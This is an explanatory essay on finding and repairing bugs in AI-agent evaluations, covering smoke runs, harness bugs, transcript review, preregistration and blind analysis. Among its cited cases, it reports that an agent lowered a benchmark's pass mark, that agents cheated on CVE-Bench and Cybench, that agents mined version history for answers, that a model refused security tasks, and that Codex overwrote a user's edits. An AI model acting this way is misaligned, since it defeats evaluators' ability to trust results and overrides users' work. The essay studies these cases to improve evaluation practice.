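One of the two rehearsal agents in the materials study lost 39.2 hours because nobody answered a message about an account limit. The researcher therefore ran the main sessions without an interactive screen and checked the account balance first. Because the main sessions would now run differently from the rehearsal, the researcher started one agent alone and made it pass nine tests before the other 15 could begin. The tests checked for a growing transcript, the correct database files and at least one simulation job that had returned its result, among other things. Unlike the rehearsal agents, this one counted in the analysis. The memory team could avoid using a counted agent as a test by repeating its smoke run after any major repair.

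The team should confirm that agents are working before it looks at their scores. While Shahidi and colleagues were developing their system, one model scored 0% because its name in the settings was invalid. The agent building the benchmark took the score as a sign of low ability and lowered the pass mark from 80 to 60. The researchers later had to withdraw their approval of the benchmark. Counting the model's replies and tool calls would have shown that it had done nothing.

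A smoke run also gives the team an early look at how the arms compare, which can influence what it decides to repair or drop. Chen had planned to include an agent from another company in a second experiment about sessions that break down into repetition or confusion. None of the agent's 120 pilot sessions broke down, so Chen dropped it under a rule written beforehand and reported the change. The rule guarded against an improvised decision, but without that agent the experiment could no longer show whether the effect extended to that company's models. The memory team can reduce the influence of an early look by hiding the names of the arms from whoever reviews the smoke run.

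Some faults appear only when many sessions run together. In the main part of the materials study, a shared folder put one agent's files into the workspaces of two others, and a false message about the computer system led four agents to abandon calculations that were working. A rehearsal with two agents had little chance of exposing either problem. Leaving out the affected agents did not change the main conclusions. In *Harness or Model?* (2026), a study of coding agents, the researchers had checked that every grader passed the correct solution, rejected the original code and gave the same verdict when repeated. The first full round of grading still produced 85 errors because the disk was full. The errors were visible and disappeared when the researchers regraded the suspect sessions. The memory team can look for such problems without paying for a model by running 400 scripted sessions at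 the study's planned speed and counting the verdicts.

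## How should bugs that appear after the first session be found and repaired?

The memory team's test scripts write short, tidy notes, but a live agent might put backticks around an order number. If the harness passes the note through a command shell, the shell will try to run the text between the backticks as a command and drop it from the note. Users of Gemini-CLI, Google's coding agent, lost parts of their commit messages (descriptions of changes to code) this way. A check before the first session would catch the bug only if somebody had thought to include backticks in the test.

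In *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 255 bugs that appear only when the model gives a reply the harness can't handle. The bugs came from public reports about the agent projects Codex, Gemini-CLI, LangChain and CrewAI. In 108 of the reports, the agent seemed to work normally but returned a wrong result without warning. The true share of silent errors is probably higher, because people can't report errors they haven't noticed.

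The same kind of model reply can cause different failures in different harnesses. When a model sent a tool a value that the harness couldn't handle, LangChain crashed in 11 of 12 reports, Gemini-CLI most often retried in a loop (13 of 29), and CrewAI usually returned a raw error message (5 of 7). A pretend model can send bad values before the run, but its programmer has to guess which ones real models will produce.

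Some of these bugs also need a long session to appear, so a five-minute test would miss them. In one report, Codex had edited several files when its harness condensed the conversation into a summary that left out those edits. The agent then drew up a new plan as if it had just started.

The model can also change after the checks have passed. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, warns that providers may update a model's behaviour without changing its name, and asks researchers to record the exact version and access date. If the memory team ran one arm in May and the other in June, an update in between could look like an effect of memory. Alternating the arms would prevent this. Providers can also override settings. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, the researchers planned to run every model at temperature 0, the least random setting,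 but the servers for GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 rejected it, so those two ran at their defaults.

Finally, a check can't detect a mistake it shares with the instrument. Kirgis and colleagues found faults in 25 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. In nine of them, the answer key conflicted with the company policy the agent had to follow. A reference solution copied from the key would pass these tasks, while an agent that obeyed the policy would fail.

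### What transcript review finds

Kirgis and colleagues found these faults by reading transcripts, the full records of what an agent read, wrote and did. They began with tasks that agents solved less than 5% of the time and tasks where more capable agents did relatively worse. They gave each task's prompt, transcript, submission and answer key to two language models, without the original verdict, and asked whether the submission should have passed. Then they checked the results by hand.

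They measured pass^5, the chance that an agent solves the same task in all five attempts. Averaged over 13 agents, it rose from 20.8% to 40.0% when they excluded the faulty tasks. The rise alone doesn't show that the tasks were faulty. The two figures imply that agents scored only about 1.6% on the excluded half, and removing 25 fair tasks that were equally hard would have raised the average just as much. The manual review is better evidence, and Kirgis and colleagues later learned that another team had already reported many of the same problems. But because the search began with low scores, it was unlikely to find tasks that agents pass without deserving to.

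In *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) describes how it searched instead for successes that agents had obtained by cheating. Three language models read each transcript, using a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, examples of what should and shouldn't count, and a category for anything else. Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases that averaged at least 5.

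Hamin and Edelman report for CAISI that agents cheated in at least 4.8% of transcripts from CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, solving the task by crashing the target server instead of using the intended weakness. In Cybench, another security benchmark, agents cheated by looking up solutions online in at least 0.3% of transcripts. CAISI found three of these Cybench cases for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for any other model. A low average rate can therefore hide a bug that affects only some of the models in a comparison.

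*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), gives an example of a problem that a simple count can reveal. UK AISI ran nine models on 71 security tasks, ten times each, which produced 6,390 transcripts. About 30% of one model's transcripts were unusually long, at around 800 messages. In these sessions, the model repeatedly refused to do the task, mostly by typing its refusal into the tool for submitting answers. It used that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. A pass rate would have counted these sessions as failures to solve the task, although the model never tried to solve it.

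AISI acknowledges that it had no fixed procedure for the manual reading and that some of its automatic scans covered only part of the transcripts. It also chose failed attempts for the first round of reading. So none of the three reviews gave equal attention to undeserved passes and undeserved failures. The memory team could give both equal attention by reading, say, 25 passes and 25 failures from each arm. Before that, it should compare the arms on things a program can count, such as session lengths, refusals, cut-off replies and missing verdicts.

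The reviews also differ on whether a reviewer should know the original verdict. Kirgis and colleagues withheld it, while CAISI gave it to its reviewer models because they struggled to work out whether an agent had succeeded. Both choices make sense, since a reviewer looking for successes obtained by cheating has to know which sessions succeeded, but one regrading a session shouldn't be influenced by the old grade.

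Reviewer models also make mistakes. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with reviewers that flag too much, then using human judgements to refine the rules. CAISI found that false alarms fell when it gave reviewers the intended solution, and fell again when it rewrote unclear task rules. For example, its old CVE-Bench prompt told agents to use only the files provided, although CAISI thought it reasonable for them to download the target's source code. Kirgis and colleagues recommend testing reviewer models against human labels on transcripts that weren't used to write the rules.

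### Letting the scores point to bad tasks

Statistics can narrow down which tasks to read. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) describes a method by Sanmi Koyejo, Sang Truong and colleagues for finding questions with unusual patterns of results, such as those that a surprisingly large number of models get wrong. A language model then explains what might be wrong with each question, and human experts decide. In one benchmark, the grader had rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00" because the listed answer was "$5". After one set of corrections, the model DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place.

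Across nine benchmarks, 84% of the questions that the method flagged had real flaws. This figure is its precision, which doesn't show how many flawed questions it missed. Suppose that 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions are flawed, and experts check the 25 most suspicious ones and find 21 flaws. Then

precision = 21/25 = 84%

sensitivity = 21/50 = 42%

and 29 flawed questions remain. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) tested several detection methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in which people had already marked the invalid questions. No single method found them all.

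This approach works best for a benchmark that many models have taken. The memory study has one model and two arms, so it has few results to compare for each task. The approach would also miss any bug that affects all tasks equally. For example, if the harness lost a fifth of the control arm's sessions at random, no task would stand out.

### Repairing an instrument after a disappointing result

Anyone who reviews a finished session could already know, or find out, which arm is ahead. *EA-Graph* describes in unusual detail several repairs to its instrument that were made in this situation.

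In their study, a coding agent maintains a TypeScript copy of a Python program. When a new version of the original arrives, the agent must decide whether its earlier check of each of 96 functions still holds, no longer holds, or can't be settled because part of the new version is missing. In one arm, the agent has anchored memory, which stores a fingerprint of the exact values and logic behind each check so that software can list the checks whose basis has changed. In the second, it has notes in ordinary prose, and in the third, it has no record. The researchers expected anchored memory to help.

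They generate the programs automatically, and each one must pass two checks before any agent sees it. The first confirms that the copy passes all 576 hidden tests for the old version and the expected smaller number for the new one. The second rebuilds the copy mechanically from the new version and confirms that the rebuilt copy passes only 561 to 570 tests, because some of the material is missing. These are good known-answer tests, but neither can show what else an agent will find in its workspace or how it will understand the question.

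In an early round of the *EA-Graph* study, agents in 19 of 24 sessions found the previous version of the program in the version history and compared it with the new one. Agents could do this with or without memory, and the three arms had about the same results. The researchers then removed the original program from version control. CAISI describes a similar leak in SWE-bench Verified, where agents searched the history for future versions of the code.

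Another session used the dates on the files to work out what had changed. The researchers then gave all the files the same recent date, but one session took this to mean that everything had been rewritten. They finally gave every file the oldest date in the folder.

The last repair was to the question. The original wording asked which functions were affected by a change to "something they depend on". Many agents took this to include any change in a file that the function uses. On that reading about 88 of the 96 functions were affected, but the scorer counted only the 17 or so that used a changed or missing value or piece of logic. The study's score, F1, combines the share of flagged functions that are correct with the share of correct functions that the agent flags. An agent that answered the broader question perfectly would score

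F1 = 2 × 17 / (88 + 17) ≈ 0.32

The researchers added a sentence telling agents in all three arms to judge each function by the specific values and logic it uses. Before this change, the gap between the arms was close to zero. After it, the median score with anchored memory rose from 0.67 to 1.000.

There is a strong case that the researchers removed a real defect. The old question had a reasonable answer that the scorer marked as wrong. The researchers used the same new wording in every arm and did not change the memory, tools or model. They also kept scoring each session on both readings, so that others could see which question an agent had answered. They say that the rise from 0.67 to 1.000 is not evidence of a difference between the arms.

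A sceptic would object that the arms were level both when the researchers removed the version history and when they rewrote the question. If anchored memory had been far ahead in the first round, they might never have looked for either problem. Under the new wording, the agent also has to give exactly what the anchored tool produces. In 13 of the 14 later sessions with the tool, the agent's answer matched the tool's list.

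The other arms' scores would help to decide between these readings, but the paper gives medians from before and after the rewording only for anchored memory. Anchored memory's old median of 0.67 is about twice what an agent would get for a perfect answer to the broader question, so misreading probably doesn't explain the scores by itself. If the other arms also had medians near 0.67, they did far better under the old wording than in a later round, when they scored 0.27 and 0.29. Even that drop wouldn't prove that the new wording hurt them, because the early sessions may have differed in other ways.

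### What the registered rounds settle

A team that revises its instrument after every disappointing round can get a false positive by chance. Suppose memory makes no difference and each round has an independent 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive within four rounds is then 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%.

*EA-Graph* guarded against this by registering its predictions and running new sessions on seven programs. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the smaller of two models, anchored memory beat both prose notes and no record on all seven. The medians were 1.000, 0.270 and 0.286 respectively. If each program were equally likely to favour either arm, the probability of a result this one-sided would be 2 × (1/2)⁷ ≈ 0.016 for each comparison. The researchers chose their statistical test after seeing the results, but a simple count of wins gives the same p-value.

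With Claude Sonnet 5, the registered predictions failed. Anchored memory scored 1.000 on all seven programs, but the arm with prose notes also scored 1.000 on three of them, and the arm with no record did so on four. Removing these ties left too few programs for either comparison to reach statistical significance.

One bug remained in both rounds. The workspaces contained compiled files from an even older version of the program, and two of the Sonnet sessions without anchored memory relied on them. These sessions scored 0.694 and 0.718, the lowest scores in that round. The bug favoured the hypothesis because it lowered scores in the arms that the researchers expected to lose. If both sessions had scored 1.000, the p-values would have risen from 0.125 and 0.25 to 0.25 and 0.5. The researchers found the bug late in the study and did not fix it, but they reported it and said that fixing it would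 weaken the case for a difference.

The Haiku round makes luck an unlikely explanation for the gap, but it can't show whether the revisions had biased the instrument, because new sessions with a biased instrument will repeat the bias. The results therefore support only the narrow conclusion that anchored memory helps this smaller model when there is no version history and the question concerns exact values. This can happen when, for example, a supplier delivers a new version of its software as a folder of files. Someone could run all three arms with both questions to learn how much the wording contributed.

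### A registered measure can also be wrong

Preregistration means publicly committing to the hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data, but it doesn't ensure that the instrument works. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* tested agents that collect trade records from an unreliable data service. It predicted that faults that get worse as an agent makes progress would do more harm than steady faults with the same average severity. The registration specified an agent that did all of the work itself and a scorer that would judge its final submission.

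The first run used a replacement in which the harness did much of the agent's work and the score was the share of the correct records that the agent had fetched. It couldn't detect the predicted effect. The scoring removed duplicate records and unwanted rows containing totals, so an agent that failed to remove them didn't lose points. Retrying after a fault didn't lower the score either. A model could change its score only by skipping a page, and none did in 120 sessions.

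This run produced the difference of 0.000 mentioned earlier, the same for all three models. The 95% interval was narrow because the models never did anything that could change their scores, so it isn't strong evidence that there is no effect. The researchers had also run a simulation that put the chance of detecting a large effect at 99.8%, but it changed the scores directly, so it tested the statistics and not the instrument.

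A known-answer test would have revealed part of the problem, because a script that kept every duplicate would have scored the same as one that removed them. A few rehearsal sessions would probably have shown that models never skip. Replacing part of an instrument can introduce new bugs, so a team should repeat its pre-run checks after every replacement or repair.

The researchers disclosed the change, which registration had exposed, and repeated the experiment with the registered instrument. GPT-5 now did worse under worsening faults by 0.011 (95% interval 0.002 to 0.023, p = 0.034), while the other two models showed no significant effect. Under the registered rule, one frontier reasoning model was enough to confirm the prediction. But when the researchers scored the same sessions against the correct records, the difference for GPT-5 was almost zero. Registration had committed them to a bad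 scorer, whose scores depended more on the form of a submission than on its content. In a separate test, it had given invented records the same score as correct ones, 0.987.

### Which rules should a team set in advance?

In Vaccaro's preregistration template, researchers state the exact models, settings and prompts, the rules on retries and unusable replies, and how many prompts and models they tried during development. To show why this matters, Vaccaro tested whether language models are biased toward a number they have just seen, using 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other choices. Some combinations showed a strong bias toward the number and others a strong bias away from it, so a researcher who reported only a few could have supported either conclusion.

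The memory team should add rules for repairs. One should cover how to assign blame when an agent and a harness fail together, because people often disagree about this. In the bug reports that Chen and colleagues studied, users had submitted changes to the harness for 114 of the 255 bugs, and the developers had accepted 43 of them. In one case, Codex overwrote a user's edits without asking. The user wanted the harness to check for newer versions of a file, but a developer replied that the problem had to be solved in the model.

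A researcher who has seen the result could easily blame failures in the favoured arm on the harness and failures in the other arm on the model. The memory team might, for example, repair the harness so that it accepts badly formatted notes. This could be right if the study is meant to test whether notes help, but wrong if it is meant to test whether the agent can manage its own notes. The team should decide whether the harness will accept such notes before it sees any results.

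The rules should also say which work to repeat after a repair.

| Where the bug is | What to repeat, in both arms | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis code | Recalculate from the saved verdicts | Very little |
| Grader | Regrade every saved session | Little, unless a person or an expensive model does the grading |
| Task, environment or harness | Run the affected tasks again | Up to the full price of the study |
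| Model changed partway through | Run everything again, alternating the arms | The full price, and the old version may no longer be available |

The decision to run sessions again must not depend on which arm is ahead. Suppose memory has no effect, success rates are near 50%, and each arm has 200 sessions. If memory is behind, the team searches for a bug, finds a harmless one, repairs it and runs both arms again. If memory is ahead, the team keeps the result. Half of the time it keeps a lucky lead, and the rest of the time it gets a fresh result that averages zero. With a standard error of 5 points, the reported benefit will average

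5 / √(2π) ≈ 2 points

even though the repair changed nothing and the team treated both arms alike. Repeating only the memory arm would produce a bias of about 1 point. Repeating more of the study therefore doesn't help if disappointment is what triggers the search. The team has to schedule the same audit for every possible result, for example by reading the 100 transcripts before anyone compares the arms. This takes more time than investigating one surprising result, and much of it will go into reading sessions with nothing wrong.

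### Hiding the result while debugging

The team can reduce the influence of its hopes by hiding the names of the arms from the person who repairs the instrument. This works well for disputes about a verdict, because that person can settle them with only the task, the final database and the agent's last message. It works less well for faults in the memory tool, because anyone who reads a transcript with notes in it will know which arm it came from, and removing the notes could also remove the evidence of the bug.

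Blind analysis, in which physicists hide the final result from themselves, is stricter. For example, a colleague of the memory team could pick a secret number between −20 and 20 and have the analysis program add it to the difference between the arms. The team would see a benefit of, say, 13 points without knowing whether the real figure was 3 or 23. It would repair the instrument, declare it final, and only then subtract the secret number.

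The team would also have to hide the success rate of each arm, since anyone could calculate the difference from those. The colleague should choose a new secret number after each repair, because if the number stayed the same, the team could see whether the repair had raised or lowered the result. Blinding can also make bugs harder to notice, because an implausible result is sometimes the first sign of one. The colleague could watch for impossible values and report them without revealing which arm is ahead.

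### Showing the repair to others

Once the study is finished, the team should publish each arm's score before and after every repair that affected the results. This takes almost no work if the team has kept the old records, and it lets readers see which way each repair moved the difference between arms. The *EA-Graph* paper would be more convincing with these scores for its reworded question. The team should also say whether it knew the direction of a bug's effect when it made the repair, as Zavattari and colleagues did.

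An outside reviewer may notice a problem that the whole team has missed, as happened with Otterson's limit on reply length. Outsiders need the transcripts to find such problems. After users discovered the leak in SWE-bench Verified's version history, they could check its effect on the leaderboard because the benchmark's maintainers had published the session records. CAISI learned from other evaluators' transcripts that it had been running the same benchmark with internet access while they had not.

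Publishing transcripts can reveal answers that later models learn in training, and it may expose companies' secrets or private data. Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators controlled access. The *EA-Graph* researchers publish their methods and a register of incidents but release the generated programs and answers only on request. Each copy contains a different marker, so if the material appears online or in a model's training data, the researchers can tell whose copy leaked.
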